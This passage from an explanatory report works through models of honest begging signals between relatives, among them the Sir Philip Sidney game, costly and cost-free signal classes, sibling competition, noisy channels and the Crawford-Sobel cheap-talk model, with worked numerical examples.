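Even when both players would do better without signals, a needy signaler loses by giving them up on its own. A donor that expects requests takes silence to mean that the signaler is healthy, so it gives nothing, whereas in the always-give equilibrium it would give without being asked. The needy signaler's inclusive fitness therefore drops from 1.15 to 0.70. It has no way to show that it is silent because it has stopped signaling and not because it is healthy.

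The donor can't gain by changing strategy first either. While signalers are honest, a silent one is healthy, and giving it the resource brings the donor 1.30, compared with 1.325 for keeping it, so the two players would have to change together.

The better outcome is just as hard to leave, as it was with free signals at k = 0.8, and a signaler who starts asking alone now also wastes 0.25. Bergstrom and Lachmann describe this as a coordination game, in which it matters more to each player that their expectations match than what those expectations are. In the running example, when k is between 0.50 and 0.55, the signaler also prefers to match on requests while the donor prefers to match on silence.

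Any account of how costly begging arose therefore has to explain why a population that was doing better without signals came to use them. In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick simulated individuals who learn from experience. In many games where honesty was stable, the learners instead settled on never signaling and always giving.

### Need on a continuous scale

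A game with only two levels of need might be a special case. In 1992 the biologists Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen published a version in which need and signal strength can each take any value. The signaler survives with probability x if it goes without the resource, and the donor survives with probability y if it gives the resource away. Both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and each player knows only its own. Since x now stands for the signaler's condition, the signaler's need is 1 − x. The donor's loss from giving is 1 − y.

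Suppose signals are honest, so the donor can work out x. It gets y + k by giving and 1 + kx by keeping, leaving out the signal cost, which is the same either way. It therefore gives if

y ≥ 1 − k(1 − x).

Under the earlier rule, the donor gives only if its loss is at most k times the signaler's need. Since the donor's chance of surviving without the resource, y, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a signaler whose own chance without it is x receives the resource with probability k(1 − x). At k = 0.5, a signaler with a chance of 0.2 gets help from donors whose chance is at least 0.6, which is 40 percent of them.

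The cost of each signal follows from how much a signaler would gain by exaggerating slightly. Suppose a signaler in condition x claims to be worse off by a tiny amount ε.

1. The donor's threshold falls by kε, so the claim wins over an extra share kε of donors.
2. Each of these donors was on the edge of giving, so its loss is k(1 − x).
3. The signaler gains 1 − x from such a donor and counts the donor's loss at weight k, for a net gain of (1 − x)(1 − k²).
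4. The exaggeration is therefore worth k(1 − k²)(1 − x)ε, and the stronger signal has to cost that much more.

A signaler with x = 1 has no need and pays nothing. Adding up the increments from there gives the cost of an honest signal for each condition:

c(x) = k(1 − k²)(1 − x)²/2.

The average of (1 − x)² over all conditions is 1/3, so the average cost is k(1 − k²)/6. At k = 0.5, the average cost is 0.0625 and the neediest signaler's cost is 0.1875. The average cost is highest near k = 0.58. It is lower at high relatedness because the signaler has less reason to exaggerate, and at low relatedness because so few donors give that exaggerating gains little.

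### When guessing beats asking

Without signals, the donor in the continuous game has to treat every signaler as average, with x = 0.5. The donor gives if y is at least 1 − k/2, so well-off donors give to every signaler and the rest never give. Bergstrom and Lachmann call this guesswork and compare it with the honest equilibrium. The formulas below show how much each player gains relative to a game in which donors never give.

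| | Costly honest signals | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Signaler's gain | k/6 | k/4 − k³/8 |
| Donor's gain | k⁴/6 | k²/8 |

The signaler does better under guesswork if k² < 2/3 (k below about 0.816), and the donor does better if k² < 3/4 (k below about 0.866). Costly signals therefore leave both players worse off at any relatedness below about 0.816, a range that includes full siblings (0.5) and, according to Bergstrom and Lachmann, most biologically plausible cases.

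| Relatedness | Signaler: honest / guesswork | Donor: honest / guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.083 / 0.109 | 0.010 / 0.031 |
| 0.84 | 0.140 / 0.136 | 0.083 / 0.088 |
| 0.90 | 0.150 / 0.134 | 0.109 / 0.101 |

The donor gains little at k = 0.5 because of signal costs, not bad decisions. With full information and no signal costs, it would gain k²/6, or 0.042, but its share of the signaler's costs reduces that by three quarters.

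The exact thresholds depend on the assumption that every condition is equally common. Bergstrom and Lachmann also solve the game for any distribution of conditions. The cost of an honest signal depends on the distribution of donors' conditions, because that determines how many more donors would give in response to a small exaggeration. The distribution of signalers' conditions doesn't affect the cost. Each type's signal must cost enough to deter imitation by the type in slightly better condition, and these costs add up down to the neediest type, however few signalers are in each condition.

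A rare type can therefore increase the signal cost for every needier type. Bergstrom and Lachmann found this disturbing, and suspected that common signalers would use a less costly signal and let the rare type cheat by sending it too. Signals shared by several types can also be stable, so the high costs result partly from requiring each type to send a different signal.

### Measuring the cost by the parent's loss

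Parents feeding their young usually face a question of how much, not whether. The biologist Charles Godfray modeled this in 1991. A chick knows its own condition and begs at some intensity, and the parent divides food between the chick and its own future reproduction. Working from Godfray's model, the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson showed in 1999 that the cost of honest begging follows a simple rule. In the notation used here,

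signal cost = (1/k_D − k_S) × the parent's fitness loss,

where k_D is the parent's relatedness to the chick and k_S is the chick's relatedness to the parent's future young. The loss is what the parent gives up by feeding this chick more than it would feed the least needy one. If both weights are 0.5, honest begging costs the chick one and a half times what the extra food costs the parent.

The reasoning resembles that for the continuous Sidney game. A parent free to choose stops feeding when the next bit of food would bring the chick 1/k_D times what the parent loses. The chick would prefer that feeding continue until the ratio of its gain to the parent's loss falls to k_S. At the point where the parent stops, a little more food is therefore worth (1/k_D − k_S) to the chick for each unit of the parent's loss. The slightly stronger signal needed to get that food must cost the chick the same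 amount, so that it gains nothing by exaggerating.

Johnstone and Grafen's costs follow the same rule. A signaler in condition x causes an average donor loss of k²(1 − x)²/2. Multiplying this by (1/k − k) gives the cost function above. In both models the multiplier is the width of the range of disagreement for a donor loss of 1. The signal cost is lower in the two-state game because its healthy signaler is usually inside the range rather than at the top. The costs are equal only if b = d/k.

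Nöldeke and Samuelson assumed that a given signal costs every chick the same, whatever its condition. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, dropped that assumption and found that the rule is then one of infinitely many possible rules. Under another, the cost is (1 − k_D k_S) times the extra fitness the chick gets from the food. Mixtures of the two rules also keep signals honest, even when one rule has a weight above 1 and the other a negative weight.

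With Godfray's numbers, the answers differ even in sign. A chick in condition q that receives an amount of food z has fitness 1 − e^(−qz), each unit of food lowers the parent's fitness by 0.08, and both weights are 0.5. Suppose the least needy chick has q = 3 and a hungry one has q = 1. The parent does best by giving them 0.98 and 1.83 units, respectively. Under Nöldeke and Samuelson's rule, honest begging lowers the hungry chick's fitness by 0.10. Under the rule based on the chick's gain, it lowers it by 0.16. Combining the two rules with weights of 5 and −4 gives −0.14, which means that begging raises the chick's fitness even before any food arrives.

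All of these chicks are equally honest. The schedules all impose the same cost for exaggerating slightly, which for the hungry chick is 0.12 per extra unit of food. This added cost is what deters lying, so the total cost to an honest chick can be large, zero or negative. A signal can therefore be honest even if only liars bear a cost.

Számadó and colleagues conclude that a cost of begging measured in real nests means little unless researchers compare it with both the parent's loss and the chick's gain, and know whether it varies with the chick's condition. Early readers of Godfray's model often linked honesty to substantial costs at equilibrium, but *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* reports that theorists have since moved away from that emphasis.

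### Whether the costly equilibrium holds

Godfray's equilibrium also might not last. In 1998, Miguel Rodríguez-Gironés, Magnus Enquist and Peter Cotton found it unstable in computer simulations, even though no individual can gain by departing from it alone.

The continuous Sidney game suggests caution about equilibria of this kind, because a signaler that misstates its need by e loses only ke²/2 in inclusive fitness. At k = 0.5, a signaler that misstates its need by 0.1 loses 0.0025, so selection against small departures is very weak. In Maynard Smith's original two-state game, a needy signaler can only ask or go without, and in the running example at k = 0.6, it loses 0.5 by going without. The instability result therefore doesn't carry over directly to that game.

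In 1999, Rodríguez-Gironés found that letting chicks compete directly was a possible remedy. In this model, two chicks share a nest, and the parent decides how much food to bring by watching how hard they beg. The parent does not control how the food is divided, which depends on the chicks' relative efforts. Begging therefore informs the parent and also wins a chick a larger share. With this change, the signaling equilibrium is stable.

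Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Lachmann (2001), in *Role of begging and sibling competition in foraging strategies of nestlings*, acknowledged that the remedy was unrealistic because most parents have some control over which chick gets fed and don't see everything the chicks do to get food. In cavity nests, for example, chicks jostle for the place nearest the entrance while the parents are away.

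Their new models therefore separated begging, which parents can see, from jostling, which they can't. When which chick got fed depended mainly on jostling, the chicks stopped begging and the parents delivered a fixed amount of food, much as an uninformed donor does in the Sidney game. When begging and jostling counted equally and the chicks were well matched, both chicks put their effort into begging. If one was much stronger, it jostled while the weaker one begged.

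Overall, chicks wasted more of their resources when signaling evolved than when it didn't. Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues inferred that if natural selection could act on how food is shared in the nest, signals would end up playing only a minor part.

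## Free signals that sort needs into broad classes

With two states of need, as in the running example, signalers either reveal their state completely or tell the donor nothing. With more states, they can reveal their need roughly, because several states can share a signal. A chick with one call for hunger and another for contentment tells its parent less than a chick with a different call for every degree of hunger. But two calls need only one boundary between levels of hunger, and if that boundary falls in the right place, neither call has to reduce the chick's chance of survival.

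### Three states and four equilibria

In *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998) showed that a single version of the Sidney game can have many signaling equilibria, and that in most of them signalers of different types share a signal. Their opening example has three equally common kinds of signaler and two equally common kinds of donor. They also call the donors "needy" and "healthy", but this report calls them "hard-pressed" and "comfortable" to distinguish them from the signalers.

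| Player | State | Survives without the resource | Loss from going without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaler | Desperate | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Signaler | Needy | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Signaler | Healthy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Donor | Hard-pressed | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Donor | Comfortable | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A donor can't tell which type sent a shared signal, so it gives if its own loss is at most k times the average need of the signalers who use that signal. At k = 0.5, a hard-pressed donor gives only if the average need is at least 0.6, which only the desperate reach on their own. A comfortable donor gives if the average is at least 0.2, which every group reaches except the healthy on their own.

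The example then has four equilibria. The table shows gains in average inclusive fitness over a game in which donors never give, at k = 0.5 and with the lowest signal costs that sustain each equilibrium. In each equilibrium, the signal of least need is free.

| Types that share a signal | Comfortable donors give to | Hard-pressed donors give to | Signal costs | Signaler's gain | Donor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
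| All three | Everyone | Nobody | None | 0.175 | 0.050 |
| Desperate and needy | Desperate and needy | Nobody | 0.025 for both | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Needy and healthy | Everyone | Desperate | 0.125 for the desperate | 0.225 | 0.038 |
| None | Desperate and needy | Desperate | 0.025 for the needy, 0.150 for the desperate | 0.200 | 0.038 |

The same reasoning as before gives the signal costs. A needy signaler that poses as desperate persuades the hard-pressed donors, who are half of all donors, to give. It gains 0.4 from each of them and counts the donor's loss as 0.15, so the pose is worth half of 0.25, or 0.125. The signal for desperation therefore has to cost 0.125 more than the signal below it.

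Neither signalers nor donors do best here when each level of need has its own signal. Signalers do best when the needy and the healthy share a signal, while donors do best when nobody signals or when the desperate and the needy share one.

Lachmann and Bergstrom don't state a relatedness, k, for this example. The donors behave as described only if k is between 3/7 and 6/11 (about 0.43 to 0.55), and in that range the printed costs for complete separation (0, 0.1 and 0.2) don't quite prevent false signals. At k = 0.5, a needy signaler would gain 0.025 by passing as desperate, even after the extra signal cost of 0.1. Raising the top cost from 0.2 to 0.25 fixes the example. The printed costs for the two partly shared equilibria need no change.

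### Which groupings can be stable

The table omits one grouping, in which the desperate and the healthy share a signal while the needy have their own. Lachmann and Bergstrom prove a general theorem that excludes such cases. If signals arrive without error and donors' own conditions cover the whole range from 0 to 1, then a division of signalers into classes can be stable, at some set of signal costs, if and only if each class is an unbroken range of need.

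The proof is short:

1. Donors treat everyone in a class as having the average need of that class, as in the example.
2. Take two signals whose classes differ in average need. The signal with the higher average wins some extra donors. Call their share of all donors p and their average loss D.
3. A signaler with need n values those extra donors at p(n − kD). This value rises with n, while the difference in signal cost is the same for everyone.
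4. So if one signaler prefers the needier signal, every signaler in greater need prefers it too. The two classes can't overlap or interleave.
5. Conversely, start with classes that are unbroken ranges. Set the difference in cost between neighboring signals equal to p(n − kD) for the signaler exactly on the boundary. Everyone needier than that signaler then prefers the needier signal, and everyone less needy prefers the other one.

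Step 2 requires the two classes to differ in average need. If they don't, donors respond to both signals in the same way, so it makes no difference which signal a recipient sends. This is the case for the missing grouping, which puts the desperate and the healthy in one class and the needy in the other, because both classes have an average need of 0.4.

The theorem allows three types to be grouped into unbroken ranges of need in four ways, ten types in 512 ways, and a continuous range of need in infinitely many ways. Lachmann and Bergstrom infer that two very similar species, or even two identical situations, could end up with quite different sets of signals. In every case, the signals are honest in a limited sense, because a signaler that appears needier than another always is.

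Earlier models left out such classes largely because Godfray, like Johnstone and Grafen, solved differential equations, which assume that signal strength changes smoothly with need. But a signal shared by a class stays constant across that class and jumps at its boundary. Lachmann and Bergstrom instead chose a grouping first and then calculated the signal costs that would keep it stable. They suggest that biologists who can measure the costs of real signals could reverse the calculation to predict the classes.

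### A rare type that raises everyone's costs

Bergstrom and Lachmann suspected in 1997 that signalers would do better to let a rare type cheat than to use costly signals to distinguish themselves from it. The theorem shows that this is possible, and the three-state example shows how much signalers can gain.

Suppose that k = 0.5 and that at first all signalers are either desperate or needy, in equal numbers. The needy are the best-off type, so their signal is free, and the signal for desperation costs 0.125. Then one healthy signaler arrives. If it must have its own signal, the needy signal has to cost 0.025 to distinguish the needy from the newcomer. The signal for desperation must still cost 0.125 more than the needy signal, so its cost rises to 0.150. Every established signaler therefore loses 0.025 because of one newcomer, and a donor paired with any of them counts half of that as its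 own loss.

If the newcomer uses the needy signal instead, the established signalers lose as much by signaling, and receive as much, as they did before. Comfortable donors give the newcomer the resource, and each loses 0.05 in inclusive fitness by doing so, but such meetings are very rare. Lachmann and Bergstrom conclude that all signalers and all donors are better off with the shared signal.

Comfortable donors keep answering the shared signal as long as no more than half of all signalers are healthy. Up to that point, signalers prefer the shared signal, because separation adds to their signaling costs and takes the resource away from the healthy. Donors lose 0.0125 on average from separation when the signaler is desperate or needy and gain 0.025 when it is healthy, so they prefer the shared signal until one signaler in three is healthy. The earlier table uses that proportion, so its last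 two rows give donors the same payoff.

### Two free classes

In these examples the types are fixed, so the required signal cost depends on the gaps between them. When need varies continuously, the boundary between two classes can move, and at one position the required cost is zero.

In the continuous game described earlier, the signaler's chance x of surviving without the resource is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the donor's. Suppose signalers with x up to some boundary t signal "needy" and the rest signal "fine".

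1. The average need is 1 − t/2 among those who send "needy" and (1 − t)/2 among those who send "fine". The difference is 1/2 wherever the boundary is.
2. Donors give if their loss is at most k times the average need, so "needy" wins over an extra k/2 of all donors.
3. The losses of these extra donors run from k(1 − t)/2 to k(1 − t/2), with an average of k(3/4 − t/2).
4. A signaler exactly at the boundary has need 1 − t and counts the donor's loss at weight k. The extra donors are therefore worth (k/2) × (1 − t − k²(3/4 − t/2)) to it.

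The "needy" signal has to cost this much more than the "fine" signal. Setting the difference to zero gives the boundary at which both can be free:

t = (4 − 3k²)/(4 − 2k²).

At k = 0.5 the boundary is 13/14, so about 93 percent of signalers send "needy" and the healthiest 7 percent send "fine". A signaler on the boundary has a need of 0.071. Sending "needy" instead of "fine" would get it help from another quarter of all donors, who would lose 0.143 on average. Because k = 0.5, the signaler counts half of that loss, which is also 0.071, so it does equally well with either signal. Needier signalers do better sending "needy", while healthier ones do better sending "fine" because half the donor's loss would exceed their own gain.

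When relatedness k is 1, the boundary is 1/2 and the two classes are the same size. As k falls toward zero, the boundary moves toward 1 and nearly everyone sends "needy".

### When the healthy have to pay

If the boundary is above this point, the calculated cost difference is negative. The "fine" signal, which the healthiest signalers use to report that they don't want the resource, then has to be the more costly one.

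Lachmann and Bergstrom illustrate this at k = 1, where signaler and donor have identical interests, with the boundary between "needy" and "fine" at a survival chance of 0.9. Donors who hear "needy" assume a survival chance of 0.45 and give if their own loss is at most 0.55. Donors who hear "fine" assume 0.95 and give only if their loss is at most 0.05. A signaler with a chance of 0.8 gains 0.2 from help, so it would like help only from donors who lose at most that much. It does better by signaling "fine", because the extra donors who would respond to "needy" lose 0.3 on average. Lachmann and Bergstrom call this a "white lie", since it would make both players better off. To keep the boundary at 0.9, the "fine" signal has to cost 0.1.

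A signal cost therefore doesn't prove that the parties' interests conflict. Parties with identical interests have no reason to mislead each other if their signals are exact, but if the signals are coarse, the honest one can give a less accurate impression than the dishonest one, and a cost may be needed to hold the boundary between signals in place. A population seems unlikely to settle on such a wasteful boundary if a free one is available, but Lachmann and Bergstrom suggest that it could happen in signaling between the cells of one body. The cells share all their interests, but if they have only two signals, each with its own physiological cost, those costs determine where the boundary falls.

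### What the classes are worth

How much a donor benefits from a signal depends on how far the signal moves the donor's estimate of the signaler's need. This estimate, v, is the average need in the class. The donor gives if its own loss is below kv. Since losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share kv of donors give, and their net gain averages kv/2. The average gain over all donors is k²v²/2.

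The estimates must average out to the true average need of 1/2, whatever the signals are. The average of v² is the square of that average plus the variance of v, so

donor's gain = k²/8 + (k²/2) × variance of v.

The first term is what the donor gets by guessing without signals, and the second is the value of the information. If the donor knew every signaler's exact need, the variance would be 1/12 and the information would be worth k²/24. With two classes the variance is t(1 − t)/4, so the donor gets a fraction 3t(1 − t) of that value. This is 75 percent at k = 1 but only 20 percent at k = 0.5.

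The figure is low because "needy" is such a common signal. At k = 0.5, a donor without any signal gives if its loss is at most 0.25. Hearing "needy" raises that limit only slightly, to 0.268, while hearing "fine" lowers it to 0.018. Signaling does little more than stop donors from wasting the resource on the healthiest signalers.

The signaler's average gain, before any signal costs, is k(1 − k²/2) times the average of v². Both players' gains are therefore fixed multiples of the same quantity, and when signals are free they agree about which set of classes is best. It is the one that tells the donor most. Signal costs break this agreement with information, because a finer or more even division may tell the donor more and still leave both players worse off. At k = 0.5 the figures are:

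| Signals | Signaler's gain | Donor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Two free classes, with the boundary at 0.93 | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Two equal classes, where "needy" costs 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.016 |
| A separate costly signal for every level of need | 0.083 | 0.010 |

Two free classes raise both players' gains by about 6.6 percent over silence. The improvement is small, but the other two arrangements do worse than silence. Splitting signalers into equal halves gives the donor 75 percent of the full information, nearly four times as much as the free split, but halves the donor's gain. Lachmann and Bergstrom plotted the signalers' average gain for every possible boundary at k = 0.5, and the gain peaks where the signal cost is zero.

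### Adding more classes

Free signals can sort needs into more than two classes. A signaler with need n wants help from every donor whose loss is below n/k. A donor that estimates the need at v gives if its loss is below kv, so the signaler would most like the donor to estimate its need at n/k². At k = 0.5, that is four times the true need. The temptation to exaggerate grows in proportion to need and is absent when the signaler has no need.

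A signaler on the boundary between two free classes must like both signals equally, which means that its ideal estimate lies halfway between the two class averages. Write n₁, n₂ and so on for the boundaries, measured by need and starting from n₀ = 0 at the healthy end. The condition becomes

nᵢ₊₁ = (4/k² − 2)nᵢ − nᵢ₋₁.

At k = 0.5 the number in parentheses is 14, so the second boundary is 14 times as far from zero need as the first, and the third is 195 times as far. The last boundary has to be at a need of 1. With two classes, the boundary between them is therefore at 1/14, or 0.071, as found above. With three classes, the boundaries between them are at 1/195 and 14/195, or 0.005 and 0.072.

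The third class splits the small group of healthy signalers in two and leaves the needy class almost unchanged. Each further class also divides the signalers with the least need. The classes cluster at low need because each must be wide enough that its members don't gain by exaggerating. Signalers in serious need would exaggerate by a lot, so a free signal can't separate them from one another. At k = 0.5, anyone with a need above 0.25 would like to be taken for the neediest possible signaler.

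Lachmann and Bergstrom describe an infinite set of classes that crowds in the opposite direction, toward the most desperate signalers, and name it after the philosopher Zeno. The healthier half of signalers send the first signal, the next quarter the second, the next eighth the third, and so on. This arrangement can also be stable, but only if signal costs rise at each step. At k = 0.5, the second signal costs 0.073.

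With an unlimited number of free classes, the donor's share of the full-information gain approaches 3k²/(4 − k²):

| Relatedness | Share of signalers sending "needy", two classes | Share of full-information gain, two classes | Share of full-information gain, unlimited classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 19.9% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 54% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 67% | 76% |
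| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Between full siblings, a hundred signals convey almost no more information than two. Extra signals are useful only between relatives closer than full siblings, where the classes are more even in size.

These figures agree with the main finding of *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* (2002), that free equilibria convey relatively little, especially at low relatedness. The paper also reports that when several signalers compete for the donor's help, each becomes less inclined to display, so a free signal carries more information. That fits the figures here, since "needy" conveys little at k = 0.5 because almost everyone sends it.

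### "Talk is cheap"

*Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) shows that honest signals can be free in the Sidney game under very general conditions. It also shows that all participants do better with these signals than with silence or costly separation, the alternatives that earlier work had explored.

The continuous game supports this, with a small qualification. Any free division into classes is better for both players than silence, since it gives the donor some information at no cost. Two free classes are also better for both players than costly separation up to a relatedness k of about 0.96. Above that, separation costs so little that its extra detail is worth having. As the number of free classes grows, both players' gains overtake those from costly separation at every k below 1, even though the free signals convey less information.

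It is debatable how general the conditions are. *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* finds that free signaling is likely to be stable only if need varies greatly between signalers.

Measurements had suggested that begging takes nestlings very little energy, and some researchers had concluded that signaling theory might not apply to begging, because the theory emphasizes the fitness that animals lose by signaling. Bergstrom and Lachmann answer that the theory also covers free or nearly free signals. That is a fair reply, but low-energy begging doesn't by itself show that chicks group their needs into broad classes and use one signal for each. Számadó and colleagues later showed that even when signals distinguish every level of need, honest signalers can lose little or no fitness, provided they would lose a lot by exaggerating. A better test would be whether chicks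 with clearly different needs beg in the same way.

### The biased sender in economics

Economists had found the same kind of equilibrium years earlier. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model in which an informed sender gives a receiver a message, and the receiver then takes an action. Messages are free, and the two parties want slightly different things. In the standard version, which the tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* works through, the sender knows a number θ that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, but the sender wants it to equal θ + β, where β is a fixed bias. For example, the sender could be a financial adviser who always wants the client to invest a little more than is good for the client.

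The sender can't reveal θ exactly, because if the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add β to each one. But the sender can report a range that contains θ, and the receiver responds with the middle of that range. A sender at the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two responses. This condition, also used above for the Sidney game, makes each range wider than the one before it by 4β. With β = 0.05, there can be at most three ranges, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

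The number of ranges is limited because the bias is constant. Two ranges are possible only if β is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12. Above 1/4, free messages convey nothing. In the continuous Sidney game, the corresponding bias is n(1/k² − 1), which falls to zero as need does. Some signalers are therefore always healthy enough to admit it, so at least two free classes exist at any relatedness above zero, and there is no upper limit on their number. At low relatedness, though, the healthy group is so small that its honesty has very little value.

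In both models, the two parties agree before the sender learns its state that more information is better. In the standard version, the sender's average payoff is the receiver's minus β², however many ranges they use. A biased sender would commit to complete honesty in advance, but it can't keep that commitment once it knows θ.

Blume (1996), in *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity*, compares Crawford and Sobel's model of partly aligned interests with another that economists call partial common interest. In the latter, roughly, the sender's types fall into groups, and each type prefers being recognized as a member of its own group to being taken for a member of another. The two-state Sidney game fits this description when k is above 0.75 in the running example, because healthy signalers then want the donor to know they are healthy. The continuous game is closer to Crawford and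 Sobel's case, because signalers just on either side of a boundary are nearly indifferent between the two groups.

With free messages, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything, as Blume notes and the two-state game showed at k = 0.8. Blume asks when such an outcome could give way to a more informative one. A few players might begin to use messages that nobody has used before. They lose nothing as long as the others respond to these messages as they do to all the rest, and the new code can spread if it is itself an equilibrium. With partial common interest, this test rules out the uninformative outcome, but Blume has to relax it for Crawford and Sobel's model.

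Suppose that in the continuous Sidney game, with k = 0.5, everyone has been making the same call, and a few signalers introduce two new ones for "needy" and "fine". Donors still assume the old call comes from an average signaler, with a need of 0.5. Signalers near the boundary between "needy" and "fine" do better with that assumption than with either new call. About 6 percent of signalers, those with needs between 0.067 and 0.129, would go back to the old call, so the two new calls aren't an equilibrium until donors stop interpreting the old call this way.

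Lachmann and Bergstrom acknowledge that the stability of a shared signal depends on how donors respond to signals that nobody sends at equilibrium, which their model doesn't settle. Nobody gains by using an unfamiliar call if donors treat it as a version of one they know, but some signalers will switch to it if donors take it as a sign of intermediate need. Lachmann and Bergstrom point out that complete separation has the same weakness, and that most earlier models hid it by treating a signal and its cost as the same thing. Two calls can cost the same and still sound different, as every free equilibrium requires. *On the evolutionary stability of zero-cost pooled-equilibrium signals* gives more weight to possible new signal forms, and argues that shared free signals should be uncommon in nature because little prevents such forms from arising.

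## Where free signaling breaks down

The two free classes in the continuous game depend on a small group of signalers who need almost nothing, the 7 percent who say "fine" at k = 0.5. In a population without them, nobody has a reason to use the second signal.

### How widely needs must vary

In *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives*, Brilot and Johnstone (2003) found that whether cost-free signaling works depends on how much need varies among donors as well as among signalers. It also requires that the least needy signalers stand to gain much less than the neediest.

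Suppose that in the continuous game, signalers' chances of surviving without the resource range evenly from 0 to h instead of from 0 to 1, while donors' chances still range from 0 to 1. The healthiest signaler then has a need of 1 − h.

1. Put the boundary between "needy" and "fine" at a survival chance of t. The average need is 1 − t/2 among those who say "needy" and 1 − (t + h)/2 among those who say "fine".
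2. Saying "needy" wins over an extra kh/2 of all donors, who lose k(1 − t/2 − h/4) on average.
3. Both signals can be free if a signaler on the boundary is indifferent between them, so its need, 1 − t, must equal k times that loss. This gives t = (1 − k² + k²h/4)/(1 − k²/2).
4. The boundary must lie below h, or nobody says "fine". That requires h > (1 − k²)/(1 − 3k²/4).

At k = 0.5, h must be above 0.923, so the healthiest signaler's need must be below 0.077. In other words, the neediest signaler must stand to lose more than 13 times as much as the least needy. The general ratio is 4/k² − 3, which is stricter than the 1/k² that applies when there are only two states of need:

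| Relatedness | Ratio of greatest to least need, two states | Same ratio, continuous need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 64 | 253 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The two-state figures use the most favorable donor loss. In the continuous game, many donors lose very little by giving, and a healthy signaler is tempted to exaggerate to them. If no donor lost less than 0.2, the required ratio at k = 0.5 would fall from 13 to about 8.

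Brilot and Johnstone apply their result to birds whose young are helpless at hatching and depend on their parents for food. Early in the chicks' growth, parents can more easily meet the brood's demands, so chicks are more likely to be full. They predict that free signals are more likely to be stable then, and more informative to parents. Later, when parents struggle to meet those demands, free and informative signals are unlikely to persist.

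Full chicks make a large difference in the continuous game too. Suppose 30 percent of chicks are full and have no need, while the others' needs range evenly from 0 to 1. At k = 0.5, two free signals give the parent 57 percent of the benefit of full information, compared with 20 percent when all chicks' needs range evenly. If every chick is hungry and the hungriest stands to lose only five times as much as the best fed, two free signals can't be stable, so either the parent must guess or begging must become costly.

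### Distant relatives and rival siblings

Even when needs vary enough, a free signal may have little value to the donor. When relatedness k is low, only about k²/4 of signalers say "fine", and the signal's value is roughly k⁴/32, so halving k divides the value by about 16. The value is about 0.002 at k = 0.5 and 0.0001 at k = 0.25. If listening reduced a donor's payoff by more than that, the donor would do better to ignore the signal.

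Signals that reduce the sender's fitness can convey more information, but they don't solve the problem. At k = 0.25, dividing signalers into two equal classes would give the donor information worth 0.002, but the "needy" signal would have to reduce its sender's fitness by 0.059. Half of all signalers would bear that loss. Averaged over all signalers and weighted by k, it would amount to 0.007 for the donor, which is more than the information is worth.

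Brilot and Johnstone found in *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* that free signaling works better when signalers compete. Exaggerating need harms the donor, and when a signaler has rivals, it may also take the resource from a sibling who needs it more.

To see the size of this effect, suppose a parent has one resource and several young, with k = 0.5 between every pair of individuals. The parent favors young who say "needy", chooses at random among those who send the same signal, and gives only if its loss is at most k times the chosen one's estimated need. The free boundary then moves as follows:

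| Number of rivals | Need at the boundary | Share sending "needy" | Share of the variation in need that the signal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 93% | 20% |
| One | 0.23 | 77% | 53% |
| Three | 0.31 | 69% | 64% |
| Very many | 0.33 | 67% | 67% |

With very many rivals, another sibling will almost certainly signal need, so a request mainly affects which sibling gets the resource. A signaler then asks only if its need exceeds half the average need of the siblings who ask.

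This restraint depends on the rivals being related to each other. If the rivals are half-siblings (k = 0.25) and everything else stays the same, the boundary drops from 0.23 to 0.13. If they have no stake in each other's survival, there is no free boundary, because a signaler loses nothing by taking the resource from a rival.

Johnstone studied costly signaling between competing siblings in 1999. In the continuous game, competition reduces the average cost of revealing every level of need. At k = 0.5, the average cost per signaler falls from 0.063 without rivals to 0.052 with one and 0.038 with three. Most signalers would lose to a needier sibling even if they exaggerated slightly, so a small cost is enough to deter them. The neediest usually win, and the cost of their signal rises from 0.19 without rivals to 0.23 with three.

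All of these figures are based on the assumption that the parent decides who gets the resource. In the models by Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues, chicks stopped begging when jostling mainly determined who got it.

### Signals that go astray

So far, donors have received every signal as sent, but Lachmann and Bergstrom also analyze signaling with errors. In their example from the continuous game at k = 0.5, the needier half of signalers say "needy" and the other half say "fine", but donors receive one signal in ten as the other. The "needy" signal has to cost 0.09 without errors but only 0.06 with them.

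Errors reduce the temptation to lie in two ways. Donors trust a "needy" signal less, so an extra 20 percent of donors give in response to it, instead of 25 percent. A lie is also less likely to change what the donor hears. Saying "needy" instead of "fine" raises the chance that the donor hears "needy" from 10 to 90 percent, rather than from 0 to 100. Each effect multiplies the required cost by 0.8, so together they lower it from 0.094 to 0.06.

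Lachmann and Bergstrom point out that both players can therefore benefit from a worse channel, even though a donor facing a fixed set of signals always prefers a better channel. Here the worse channel raises the signaler's average gain from 0.090 to 0.097 and the donor's from 0.016 to 0.021. Both would gain more from silence, 0.109 and 0.031 respectively, and the errors help because they make an overly costly arrangement a little more like silence.

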